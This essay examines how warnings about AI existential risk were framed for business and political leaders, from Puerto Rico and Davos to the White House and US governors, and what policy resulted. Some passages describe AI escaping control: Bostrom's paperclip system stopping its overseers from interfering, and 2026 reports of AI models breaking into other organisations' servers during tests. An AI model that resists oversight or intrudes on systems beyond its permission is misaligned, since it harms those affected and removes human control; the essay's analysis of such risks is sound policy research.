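# How the framing of AI existential risk to business and political leaders has affected government policy

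## What is a frame, and what counts as policy uptake?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Most versions of the concern center on loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and an opportunity to do so where they are deployed. The danger grows if they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. When the report came out in February 2026, AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control. Experts disagreed widely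 about how likely it was.

The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning less than a decade later, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Since about 2014, people who share this concern have taken it to executives, ministers and heads of state, but they have not all described the same danger. Insiders compare estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Accounts of how a catastrophe would happen also differ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both accidental and intentional loss of control, including cases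 where people deliberately release a highly autonomous system. A minister who hears that AI could destroy humanity may therefore think of a malfunction, a weapon or a foreign government.

### The four functions of a frame

A speaker who chooses one of those descriptions is choosing a frame. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to select "some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. The selection promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news. Journalists who used it treated certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the source, condemned atheistic aggression and commended US support for the other side. One sentence can perform several of these four functions, and a text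 need not perform them all.

Two invented statements illustrate how much the choice of frame matters. An adviser might tell a minister, "Companies are running AI systems they do not understand, and one bad failure could kill us all." Another might say, "A rival state is racing to build superhuman AI, and if it gets there first we lose everything for good."

| Function | Industrial accident | Race with a rival state |
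|---|---|---|
| Problem | A system escapes its operators' control | A hostile government gains decisive power |
| Cause | Haste and weak safeguards at companies | The rival's ambition and slow progress at home |
| Judgement | Companies are reckless with other people's lives | The rival is an aggressor, and delay is irresponsible |
| Remedy | Licences, inspections, tests before release | Subsidies, export controls, fewer rules for domestic developers |

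The two remedies conflict, because tests before release slow down the same companies that the second adviser wants to speed up. Neither adviser named a remedy, so the minister supplies one from what Entman calls the culture, the stock of frames that most people in a society already have. Comparisons with factory and aviation safety suggest inspectors, while a comparison with the cold war suggests building faster. The cold war also produced arms control treaties, so an adviser who talks of a race and wants a treaty should ask for one explicitly.

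Real disputes about AI divide along similar lines. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) contrasts two camps. One warns of existential risk and wants global containment and research on aligning AI with human intentions. The other, the "accelerationists", sees regulation as premature and a threat to innovation and geopolitical advantage. A third camp, made up of critical scholars, rejects both visions of the future and stresses present harms such as surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias.

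What speakers leave out can matter as much as what they include. Entman notes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites debated whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time. Hardly any of them proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news, few members of the public took it up, and elites felt no pressure to discuss it. Vocabulary can also narrow a debate. Once most people use a term such as "affirmative action", a speaker who prefers another risks losing credibility or confusing the audience. People who warn about AI face the same difficulty whenever officials do not use their word for the danger.

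### Same facts or different facts

Researchers use "framing" to mean two different things. An equivalence frame presents the same facts in different words, while an emphasis frame stresses one aspect of an issue over others.

The classic equivalence experiment is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read about lives saved. Programme A would save 200 people, while programme B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose A. A second group of 155 read about the same two programmes, now labelled C and D and described in terms of deaths. Under C, 400 people would die, while under D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and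 a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose C. University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal.

All four programmes have the same expected result, since a third of 600 is 200, so expected deaths cannot explain the switch. Tversky and Kahneman explained it with prospect theory. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels worth more than a third of saving 600, so people choose the certain option. When the outcomes are described as deaths, people choose the gamble because 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600.

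The article also describes an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in which people found a vaccine less attractive when told it worked in half of all cases than when told it was fully effective against one of two equally likely virus strains. Under both descriptions, the vaccine cut the chance of disease from 20 per cent to 10. Most AI safeguards would reduce a risk without eliminating it, which leaves their advocates with the less attractive framing.

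Arguments about AI, however, mostly differ in what they emphasize. Extinction and unemployment are different outcomes, so an adviser who stresses one gives a minister different information from an adviser who stresses the other. Entman cites a survey in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question emphasized civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it emphasized public health. The effects of emphasis frames are harder to isolate, because a listener who reacts to the word "extinction" may be reacting to the claim itself rather than to its presentation. The large swing in the disease problem is therefore a poor guide to how much a new description of AI risk would change anyone's view.

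Competition between frames shrinks their effects further. In the simplest experiments, people hear one frame and then give an opinion, but in politics an opponent responds. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) that when people heard strong arguments from both sides, their opinions ended up close to those of people who had heard neither. An opponent raises considerations that the first speaker left out, and listeners who have both sides in mind can judge by their own values. They also found that the strength of an argument mattered more than how often people heard it.

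A later review, *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), supports this. It pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, negligible effects on behaviour, and small effects in the more realistic studies where frames competed. Those results concern citizens, and politicians may respond differently. But frames also compete in debates about AI. One study of AI news, summarised in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), proposed four rival narratives: existential risk, "effective accelerationism", immediate societal risks, and a balance of risks. A frame that impresses a minister in a private briefing may be much less persuasive once companies and critics have offered their own.

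### How an issue reaches a government

Even a persuaded minister has time for only a few of the problems that deserve attention. Agenda-setting research examines how some problems get that attention and others don't. In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely independent streams. The problem stream consists of conditions officials have come to see as needing action. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals and argue over which are feasible. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government, public mood and pressure from interest groups. When the three converge, a "policy window" opens, and "policy entrepreneurs", people with a proposal ready, try to get it adopted before the window closes.

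*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (Martino et al., 2026) applies the model to a modest proposal, age ratings for songs. The problem is documented harm and a gap in regulation, the policy is a technically feasible rating system, and the politics is legislative momentum and public demand. Existential risk from AI is a harder case. A speaker's frame can make a remote possibility look like a problem for government and one proposal look like the natural answer, but it gives the speaker little influence over who wins the next election.

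The streams also differ from country to country. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) finds that top-down directives such as Vision 2030 drive them in the Arab monarchies of the Gulf, whereas Western democracies rely on open competition. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) analysed opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Their preliminary findings suggest that academics steered the debate on AI while politicians were comparatively quiet. In Kingdon's terms, a warning can gain attention in the problem stream while very little happens in the politics stream.

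A focusing event can change that quickly. This is a sudden, visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda, such as a reactor accident or an oil spill. Several AI incidents in the summer of 2026 may qualify. In July OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and within days Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. Meta reported a similar case in August. ABC News connected the incidents with the fear of AI escaping control, but also reported the objection that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Such incidents could draw attention to AI, but people would still have to argue over whether they showed AI escaping control or engineers being careless.

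Experts do much of that arguing. The political scientist Peter Haas popularized the term "epistemic community" in 1992 for a network of experts who share a diagnosis and use their authority to press for action. AI safety specialists partly fit this description. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* defines loss of control almost exactly as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does, so they share an account of the problem. They agree much less on how likely loss of control is, and a government that asks its experts for a probability will get very different answers.

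Critics think the community already has too much influence. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes AI safety as an "epistemic culture" that now dominates AI governance and has shifted political aims from regulating harms to the public towards preventing catastrophes. It examines whether published research includes racial harm in the safety frame or leaves it out, which applies Entman's point about omission to a whole field.

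### The four steps of policy uptake

Policy uptake is what a government does in response to a warning. It has four steps, and each generally commits the government more than the one before.

1. Official words. A minister gives a speech, a government signs a declaration, or officials write the danger into a national strategy. Voluntary promises by companies belong here too, even when a president announces them.
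2. A new institution. The government sets up an office, institute or advisory body with the danger in its remit.
3. Money and staff. The institution gets a budget and people with the skills to do the work. An institute with three employees has barely reached this step.
4. Binding rules. A law or regulation obliges developers to do something, and an authority can penalise those who refuse.

Governments can easily issue statements without acting on them, so counting official statements overstates what a warning has achieved. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, found that where national strategies include safety language at all, it probably exceeds what institutions have the capacity to carry out. Governments can also skip steps or reverse them, for instance when a new administration closes its predecessor's institute.

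The direction of a policy response matters as well as its size. A government that accepts the race frame may spend billions on AI and cite the danger as its reason. The four steps would count that as a large response to a warning, even if the speaker who gave the warning wanted development to slow down.

### Did the frame cause the policy?

Suppose a researcher tells a minister in May that AI could end humanity, and the government announces an AI safety institute in June. Four checks help determine whether the warning influenced the decision.

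Timing is the first thing to check in a claim that a conversation led to a policy decision, because it can rule the claim out. The conversation has to precede the decision, which may be much older than the announcement. If civil servants had drafted the plan in March, a speech in May did not produce it, though it may have helped the plan survive. Political scientists who use process tracing, a method of reconstructing decisions step by step, call this a hoop test. Failing it rules out the claim, but passing shows only that the claim is possible, since many other events also preceded the decision.

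The next thing to compare is wording. If an unusual comparison or figure used by the researcher reappears in the official text, somebody in government had probably heard or read the researcher's argument. The phrase "loss of control" would be weak evidence, since any official could have found it in an international report. It also helps to check which of Entman's functions the officials adopted. They may have copied the definition of the problem but not the remedy, or added a striking phrase to a policy they had already chosen for other reasons.

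The third check is to look for rival causes. A hacking incident in April, a new government, or a large company that wants rules its smaller competitors cannot afford could each explain the institute without the speech. Comparing countries can help test the speech's influence. If a neighbouring government heard the same warning and did nothing, the warning was not enough on its own, and if another set up an institute without hearing it, the warning may not have been necessary. But countries differ in so many ways that these comparisons are seldom conclusive.

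The remaining evidence is testimony from people who were present when decisions were made. It is the most direct evidence but needs the most care, because advocates have reason to exaggerate their influence and ministers like to present decisions as their own. Notes from the time are more reliable than memoirs, and an admission is more credible when it embarrasses the witness. Even an honest official may be unable to say whether the frame made the difference, because people seldom notice that a question could have been put to them differently.

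## How has AI existential risk been presented at Davos and similar meetings?

Each January the World Economic Forum, a Swiss foundation, brings executives, politicians and invited experts to the ski resort of Davos to discuss policy. It is the best-known of these elite forums. Speakers there have warned for over a decade that humans could lose control of AI, but usually as one of several speakers on a panel about household robots, jobs or competition with China. People who feared that AI could cause human extinction made their case at greater length in smaller meetings, including an important early one in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

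### Puerto Rico and a mild open letter

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which collected the arguments for fearing AI far cleverer than people. In his best-known example, retold by Burden et al. (2023) in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, someone tells a very capable system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that it could make more by turning the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it stops its overseers from interfering because interference would mean fewer paperclips. A system could do this without hating humans if its goal were badly chosen and it were capable enough to pursue it. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and press coverage brought the idea to a wider audience.

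The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, then invited researchers and executives to a conference in San Juan. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers excluded journalists and barred participants from repeating what others said without permission. The three founders of the AI company DeepMind sat on the organising committee, and Google's general counsel joined a panel on law. The programme gave three hours each to jobs, law and the "intelligence explosion", the idea that a machine able to design better machines could quickly surpass human intelligence. Bostrom and Musk spoke about the explosion, as did Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder who helped pay for the conference and who has also presented AI catastrophe as environmental damage.

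An open letter followed within a week. The text, reproduced in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, never mentions extinction. The signatories wrote of "potential pitfalls", said AI might make it possible to end disease and poverty, and recommended research on making AI systems do what people want. They blamed nobody and asked for no regulation. The mild tone probably helped persuade DeepMind's founders and Google staff to sign alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence since 2000. More than 8,000 people eventually signed. The Future of Life Institute (2015) announced in its January newsletter that Musk had given it $10 million for a research programme, long before any government acted.

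The letter was carefully worded, but a year later Science|Business' *Hope and fear over artificial intelligence* (2016) introduced two of its signatories by their most alarming remarks. Stephen Hawking had said that AI could spell the end of the human race, and Musk had compared it with "summoning the demon". Famous signatories had drawn attention to the letter, but readers then saw it alongside the signatories' other remarks.

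### Robots at Davos, 2015 to 2018

The Davos panel on AI that January took up the much softer question of how AI, smart sensors and social technology would "change our lives" (World Economic Forum, *A Brave New World?*, 2015). In *Artificial intelligence future wows Davos elite* (2015), Carter reported for AFP that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, told a "bewildered" audience about a robot that could do all the laundry except find the missing sock. Other panellists promised machines that would mark essays and help old people into the bath. The warnings were about weapons and privacy. Kenneth Roth of Human Rights Watch asked how a machine would tell a lost child from a suicide bomber, and Russell said that a human soldier facing such weapons would last about ten seconds.

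Robohub's *Robotics, AI in the spotlight at #WEF15 World Economic Forum* (2015) lists an untelevised session on topics including "the realities of artificial superintelligence", with Russell among the discussion leaders. Another session was on whether "our technologies" would take over, and its leaders included the Archbishop of Dublin.

In September the Forum held a session at its summer meeting called "What If: Machines Outsmart Us All?". The background essay by Russell (2015), in *What if*, set out to discuss machines that advance beyond their creators' control, but turned almost at once to autonomous weapons. Russell described insect-sized drones that could shoot people through the eyes, released by the million, and argued for a treaty. Russell pointed out that the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 out of self-defence, because an arms race would have given many other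 countries the means to threaten it. Officials could act on this argument because the United Nations was already holding meetings on autonomous weapons in Geneva, and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers offered a model. There was no comparable forum for superintelligence. But a treaty on killer drones would do nothing about a misaligned system built for civilian use, so presenting the risk in terms of weapons drew attention to a different problem.

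Framing AI as a weapon also produced more agreement. The speakers at a Davos panel on robots and war included the chair of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and a former UN disarmament chief. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Experts on killer robots at Davos* (2015), they all wanted swift diplomatic action towards a binding agreement on weapons outside human control. Stop Killer Robots campaigns for such an agreement, so it had a motive to stress the consensus.

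In January 2016, Russell made the case about control itself, telling a Davos panel that if people knew a giant asteroid would hit the Earth in 75 years, they would start work on the problem right away. The comparison answers the objection that the danger is remote, since having a long time to prepare is no reason to waste it. Its weakness is that it assumes people know what is coming. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, but Russell conceded in the same session that nobody could predict the speed of AI progress, because it might depend on a few unforeseeable breakthroughs.

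The other panellists had different worries. Insurance Journal (2016) quoted the president of the Chinese search company Baidu on the value of AI for judging loans and the danger that people would grow less clever as machines took over their thinking. Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University expected far fewer lawyers and doctors. The chief technology officer of the chip company Qualcomm said that the opportunities outweighed the threats. Executives at Davos heard extinction described only with a metaphor, but that week the Forum published a forecast that 15 leading economies would lose 7.1 million jobs in five years and gain only 2 million.

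Jobs remained the main subject. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Designed to Augment Human Ability and Opportunity* (2017) summarised that year's discussion in the principle that technology should add to human capability and not replace it. Bloomberg's *Artificial Intelligence Nears the Summit of Hype in Davos* (2018) reported that Google's chief executive ranked AI above fire and electricity in importance, while Jack Ma of Alibaba warned that it would kill jobs and might start a third world war. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce called for regulation. AFP's *'Job-killing' robots, AI under scrutiny in Davos* (2018) quotes him comparing technology with financial services and consumer goods, industries in which governments were already involved, without mentioning existential risk.

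### The Luddite Award and the White House

Some opponents mocked the extinction warnings. On 19 January 2016, the day before Russell's asteroid remark, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse. The announcement named Musk and Hawking (ITIF, 2016). ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, accepted that neither was a Luddite but argued that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" frightened policymakers and would erode support for AI research. The alarmists had won 27 per cent of a public vote among ten nominees. The nominees also included campaigners for a ban on killer robots, so Russell's more concrete message was ridiculed too.

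ITIF had engaged with the arguments before mocking them. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, describes a "spirited" debate the previous June between Atkinson, Russell and other researchers about the risks and how policymakers should respond. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a blog post from a computing society, attacked the award in turn, calling the whole exercise "dumb".

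The same dispute reached the US government within months. In 2016 the White House science office held five public workshops on AI, one of them about safety and control, and collected 161 written comments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which grew out of an organisation that Yudkowsky founded, reprinted extracts in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, urged officials not to describe AI in alarming terms while the risk was speculative, and said doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction novels and "high-school debate clubs". The US Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI rested on the mistaken belief that machines could become sentient. That objection does not apply to Bostrom's example of a paperclip maker, which needs a goal and competence but not sentience.

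Professional societies were harder for the government to dismiss. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence. In the same submission, it called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and asked the government to consider limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions. In the extract that MIRI reprints, Bostrom's own institute proposed four research topics, such as how to build a learning system with no incentive to resist interruption, and did not discuss extinction.

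The government published its conclusions that October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The report described the possible loss of human control and even extinction, but concluded that these concerns "should have little impact on current policy". The committee agreed with private-sector experts that general AI, which would match people across the full range of cognitive tasks, was at least decades away. It said the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended that officials deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on the longer-term ones.

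The second argument depends on the first. If general AI is decades away, a government can pay for research and wait. If it could arrive within a few years, officials might want to license or limit the most powerful systems, which privacy concerns would give them little reason to do. In a footnote, the committee gave expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries later, but a covering letter called human-level AI very unlikely within 20 years.

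MIRI called the outcome "very promising" because the committee had acknowledged the debate and backed long-term research. But the computer scientist Hibbard, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference, suspected in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) that officials were playing down AI's importance to avoid alarming the public. The committee's reference to "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders" confirms that the warnings had reached it. Like the open letter, the committee called for more research, but this is poor evidence of influence because any science agency would readily support more research.

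President Barack Obama gave a similar answer to *Wired* magazine. He said that "all of us" had spoken to people like Musk who worried about superintelligence, and he thought it somewhat prudent to watch for signs of general AI. But he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, so Musk's concerns had reached the president without changing the government's priorities.

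### Musk and the governors

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference, at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on 23 principles for AI. These included planning for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, not cutting corners on safety in a race between developers, and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons. The California legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, in a resolution that put no obligation on any company. The endorsement counts as official words, the first of the four steps of policy uptake.

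Musk spoke about AI at a National Governors Association meeting in Rhode Island in July 2017. When Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs, Musk replied that they would do everything better than humans, but that AI was also a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* records his argument that governments usually regulate after something has gone wrong, and that with AI this would be too late. Morris (2017) described Musk as "unusually subdued" in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*.

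Higgins, in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*, explains that Musk proposed a two-stage remedy in which a new agency would first gain insight into what companies were building, then write rules. Ducey, a Republican who had spent years cutting regulation, was surprised to hear a call for rules "before we know what we are dealing with". The first stage was meant to meet that objection, but Ducey seems to have heard only the second. Musk predicted that AI companies would "squawk" about innovation and doubted that they would leave the country.

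Another governor, Democrat John Hickenlooper of Colorado, reacted very differently. He told NPR that you could have heard a pin drop, and that the governors felt they were in the presence of an Alexander Graham Bell or a Thomas Edison (*Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). In discussing the warning, he spoke of weapons and of attacks that could cut off a city's electricity or water, dangers that state governments already plan for. As a next step, he proposed that governors from both parties work through possible solutions together. When Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, under a different governor, the law mainly addressed discrimination by automated systems.

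Musk was also an imperfect messenger. According to SBS's *Elon Musk talks cars, and humanity's fate*, he first asked some of the governors to lift state laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. Critics had already accused him of using warnings about AI to polish his personal brand. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, dismissed the idea of robot takeovers as a projection of human urges, and Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, criticised the speech. By August, Musk had taken a more pragmatic tone, according to Fortune (2017).

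In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the British government went slightly further in words than the Obama administration had, saying that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously. The rest of the strategy dealt largely with investment, skills and growth, and ministers created no body to handle that risk until 2023. Oxford and Cambridge both had institutes working on existential risk, and language models had improved rapidly since 2020, so either expert influence or technical progress could explain the statement. It shows that a government could officially acknowledge the danger before ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation.

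### Davos after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, seven weeks before the next Davos meeting. Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum 2025 at Davos* (2025), a review from the diplomacy training organisation Diplo, describes three stages in the discussion of AI. In 2023, AI appeared as both a magical breakthrough and a threat to humanity. The discussion became more balanced in 2024, and 2025 brought the "End of the 'AI Doom' Era". The first stage does not fit the dates well, because the most prominent warnings of 2023, including the May statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit in November, came after that January's meeting.

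AI was easily the biggest buzzword at Davos in 2024, according to AP's *AI is the buzz, the big opportunity and the risk to watch* (2024). Whiting (2024) collected quotations from the week in *From Sam Altman to António Guterres*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of an "existential threat" from runaway AI development, and in the same speech asked for developing economies to have wider access to the technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI admitted to "our own nervousness" but argued that the way to manage it was to put the technology in people's hands. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said the global race was already on and Europe must "up its game". The Chinese premier Li Qiang called AI a double-edged sword.

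Guterres and von der Leyen addressed the same audience in the same week, but only one of them gave executives a reason to spend money. AI also drew attention away from other causes. In *Climate and health lose out in Davos*, Vanham (2024) counted about 50 chief sustainability officers with the badge reserved for a company's top participant, down from over 60 a year earlier, and quoted a former Unilever chief executive lamenting that climate had slipped down the agenda. Vanham thought business leaders were following the headlines.

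In 2025 Diplo counted 75 sessions on AI and digital technology and found that they were mostly about jobs, misinformation, cybersecurity and how companies could use AI. It also noted that speakers had largely stopped comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Warnings of catastrophe made up a smaller share of the discussion but did not disappear. In a session on AGI that Diplo described, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, warned of losing control of AI, while the computer scientist Andrew Ng stressed the benefits. In another session, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expressed concern about authoritarian governments.

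The nuclear comparison came up again a year later, on 20 January 2026, when Amodei objected to selling AI chips to China and compared the chips with nuclear weapons. According to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026), the executives' overall message was that politicians and business leaders should treat AI as a force in the struggle between major economies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said Chinese technology was only months behind.

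Amodei and Hassabis also appeared together that day in a session called "The Day After AGI". Hassabis said that a slower pace would be better for society. Amodei agreed but argued that foreign rivals made it hard to slow down. He said that if the United States withheld its chips, the contest would be between their two companies, which could probably reach an agreement. Amodei was using the race framing partly to gain time for caution, but a minister could easily hear only that China must not catch up and conclude that American companies should go faster.

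Bengio drew the opposite lesson from the Cold War the next day, arguing for negotiation with a rival, whereas Amodei had wanted to deny it AI technology. According to Digital Watch's *Davos roundtable calls for responsible AI growth*, Bengio pointed out that rival powers had cooperated to reduce nuclear risk because both stood to lose from a disaster. He said they would share the same interest in keeping AI from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. He also suggested that governments require AI developers to carry liability insurance.

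At a town hall on 22 January, Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute and an organiser of the Puerto Rico conference, used a more homely comparison, complaining that American sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI companies. He said that an inspector who finds rats in the kitchen can stop a café from selling sandwiches, but its owner may sell "AI girlfriends" to twelve-year-olds or try to build superintelligence. He mentioned superintelligence second, after a harm that parents already recognise. In Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026), Tegmark asks for binding safety standards and compares them with the clinical trials that drug companies must run. In 2015 he and the other signatories had asked for research, but by 2026 he wanted government to stop unsafe products from reaching the market.

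Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, rejected the premise of the session. Whittaker said that calling these problems "ethical" was a dog whistle that marked them as an afterthought, like smiley faces painted on the side of a bomber. Whittaker saw the problem as a few companies' control of data and computing power, which safety rules alone would not change. In a poll of the audience, 39 per cent said that they would rather not trust AI systems in their daily lives and 32 per cent said that they rather would. Tegmark and Whittaker both blamed money for the decline in talk about safety, and Tegmark said that researchers avoided the subject for fear of losing funding.

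### The Forum's risk surveys

The Forum also publishes a Global Risks Report each January, in which about a thousand experts from business, government, universities and elsewhere rate the severity of dangers over the next two and ten years. In the 2017 edition, respondents picked AI and robotics as the emerging technology with the greatest potential for harm, and also for benefit. In 2024, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" became a separate entry among the more than 30 risks in the main ranking.

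| Edition | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 30th | 5th |

These ranks hardly changed while the conversation on stage supposedly went from alarm to optimism. Respondents consistently saw AI as a serious danger over the next decade but a minor one over the next two years, which gives politicians who face an election sooner a reason to postpone action. The category covers any harm from AI to people, businesses, ecosystems or economies, not just extinction, so someone worried about unemployment and someone worried about human survival would give the same answer. Misinformation, which AI makes cheaper to produce, had its own entry and topped the two-year list in 2024 and 2025. Conflict between states over trade and technology replaced it at the top in 2026.

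### Did growth and geopolitics replace extinction?

Extinction was never the main topic at Davos. The panels of 2015 and 2016 focused on convenience, profits and jobs, with Russell as the dissenter. Alarm grew after ChatGPT's release, and Guterres used the word "existential" in a speech to the whole meeting. The optimism about growth in 2025 was in many ways a return to the Forum's usual subject.

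The discussion of geopolitics changed more. In 2015 Russell cited the danger of an arms race to argue for a treaty, but by 2024 von der Leyen was citing the race to argue for faster adoption. By 2026 heads of AI companies were presenting national advantage as a central question. The speakers had changed too. Academics had brought most of the early warnings to Davos, whereas Amodei and Hassabis ran companies that were building the technology. Company heads draw more attention than professors, but listeners also have more reason to ask what they stand to gain. For example, chip controls against China would hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors.

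The evidence for this history is uneven, because much of it comes from vivid quotations chosen by journalists and from organisers' publicity for their own events. A firmer answer would need transcripts of comparable sessions from every year, with a count of how often speakers mentioned extinction, loss of control, growth and foreign rivals. Diplo counted 275 uses of "risk" and 1,814 of "AI" in the 2025 transcripts, but the uses of "risk" could include risks unrelated to AI, such as those of bank lending.

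### On stage and in private

Public sessions are a small part of what participants do at these meetings. In 2017 the consulting firm McKinsey hosted a breakfast on AI at Davos, where Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind was a guest. Fortune (2017) mentioned the breakfast only because one of its columnists attended. Musk met some of the governors privately in Rhode Island. People may speak more frankly in private, and an official can ask a naive question without looking foolish in the press.

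A public speech shows what a speaker was willing to say to that audience and what the organisers were willing to host. Over time, such speeches are useful evidence about the Overton window, the range of views that people can voice in respectable company. A UN secretary-general who calls AI an existential threat makes it safer for a minister to do so. It is weaker evidence when speakers stop using the word "extinction" on panels, because they may have changed their minds or may be raising the subject only in private.

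Applause and silence are even harder to interpret. Hickenlooper took the silence in Rhode Island for awe, but Ducey, who was in the same room, objected. Obama's remark about Musk is better evidence because it comes from a listener and describes both the conversation and the decision that went against Musk. Such testimony is rare. The confidentiality that allowed Google's lawyer and Yudkowsky to talk freely in Puerto Rico also prevents outsiders from learning whether either persuaded the other.

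## Does it help to present AI risk as environmental damage or compare it with climate change?

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype founder who helped pay for the Puerto Rico conference, thought that polite discussion of AI left out the most important danger. In 2018 he told a conference in San Francisco that he had been calling AI an environmental risk. This side-effect framing presents AI catastrophe as unintended damage to the conditions humans need, caused by a system pursuing other goals.

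Five years later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared AI with climate change. His analogy concerns how seriously governments should take the risk and what institutions they should build to deal with it, whereas side-effect framing describes how AI might kill people.

### Tallinn's case in 2018

Tallinn began by saying that the Overton window for AI "caps out at technological unemployment." In settings where people mostly care about looking respectable, he said, the weirdest thing a speaker could raise was an effect on society. The Davos panels of those years, where speakers forecast job losses, fit his description fairly well.

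He chose the environment as a way to widen the window partly because he believed the claim was true. People can live only within a narrow range of conditions, and a temperature change of a hundred degrees, tiny by astronomical standards, would kill everyone within minutes. An AI system would have no reason of its own to keep the temperature where humans need it.

Tallinn's other reason was that he expected an environmental threat to unite people, since everybody needs roughly the same air and temperature. He also thought governments would find it easier to discuss than AI's social effects. He said that one of the principles researchers had agreed on at Asilomar the year before, which concerned human rights, could automatically prevent the Chinese from joining. He saw no problem in involving everybody if the subject were AI's long-term effects on the environment.

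In a 2019 Palladium interview, *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power*, Tallinn described a recent series of talks he had given in China. The researchers he met there took pride in being practical, but they were more willing to discuss AI's distant future than people he usually met in the West. He suggested, half-jokingly, that China could be the grown-up in the room. His explanation had nothing to do with the environment. He said that someone who had worked on AI for 40 years at an American university would already have a dismissive answer to warnings about its dangers, while Chinese researchers were newer to the field and still willing to think about the question.

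Who presented the risk may also have mattered more than how it was framed. Tallinn recalled that the philosopher Huw Price, with whom he co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had heard the arguments many times without taking them seriously. Price changed his mind after meeting a believer with a reputation for practical work in software. A minister who listens politely to Tallinn may likewise be impressed by his work on Skype, regardless of how he describes the danger.

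### How a side effect could cause extinction

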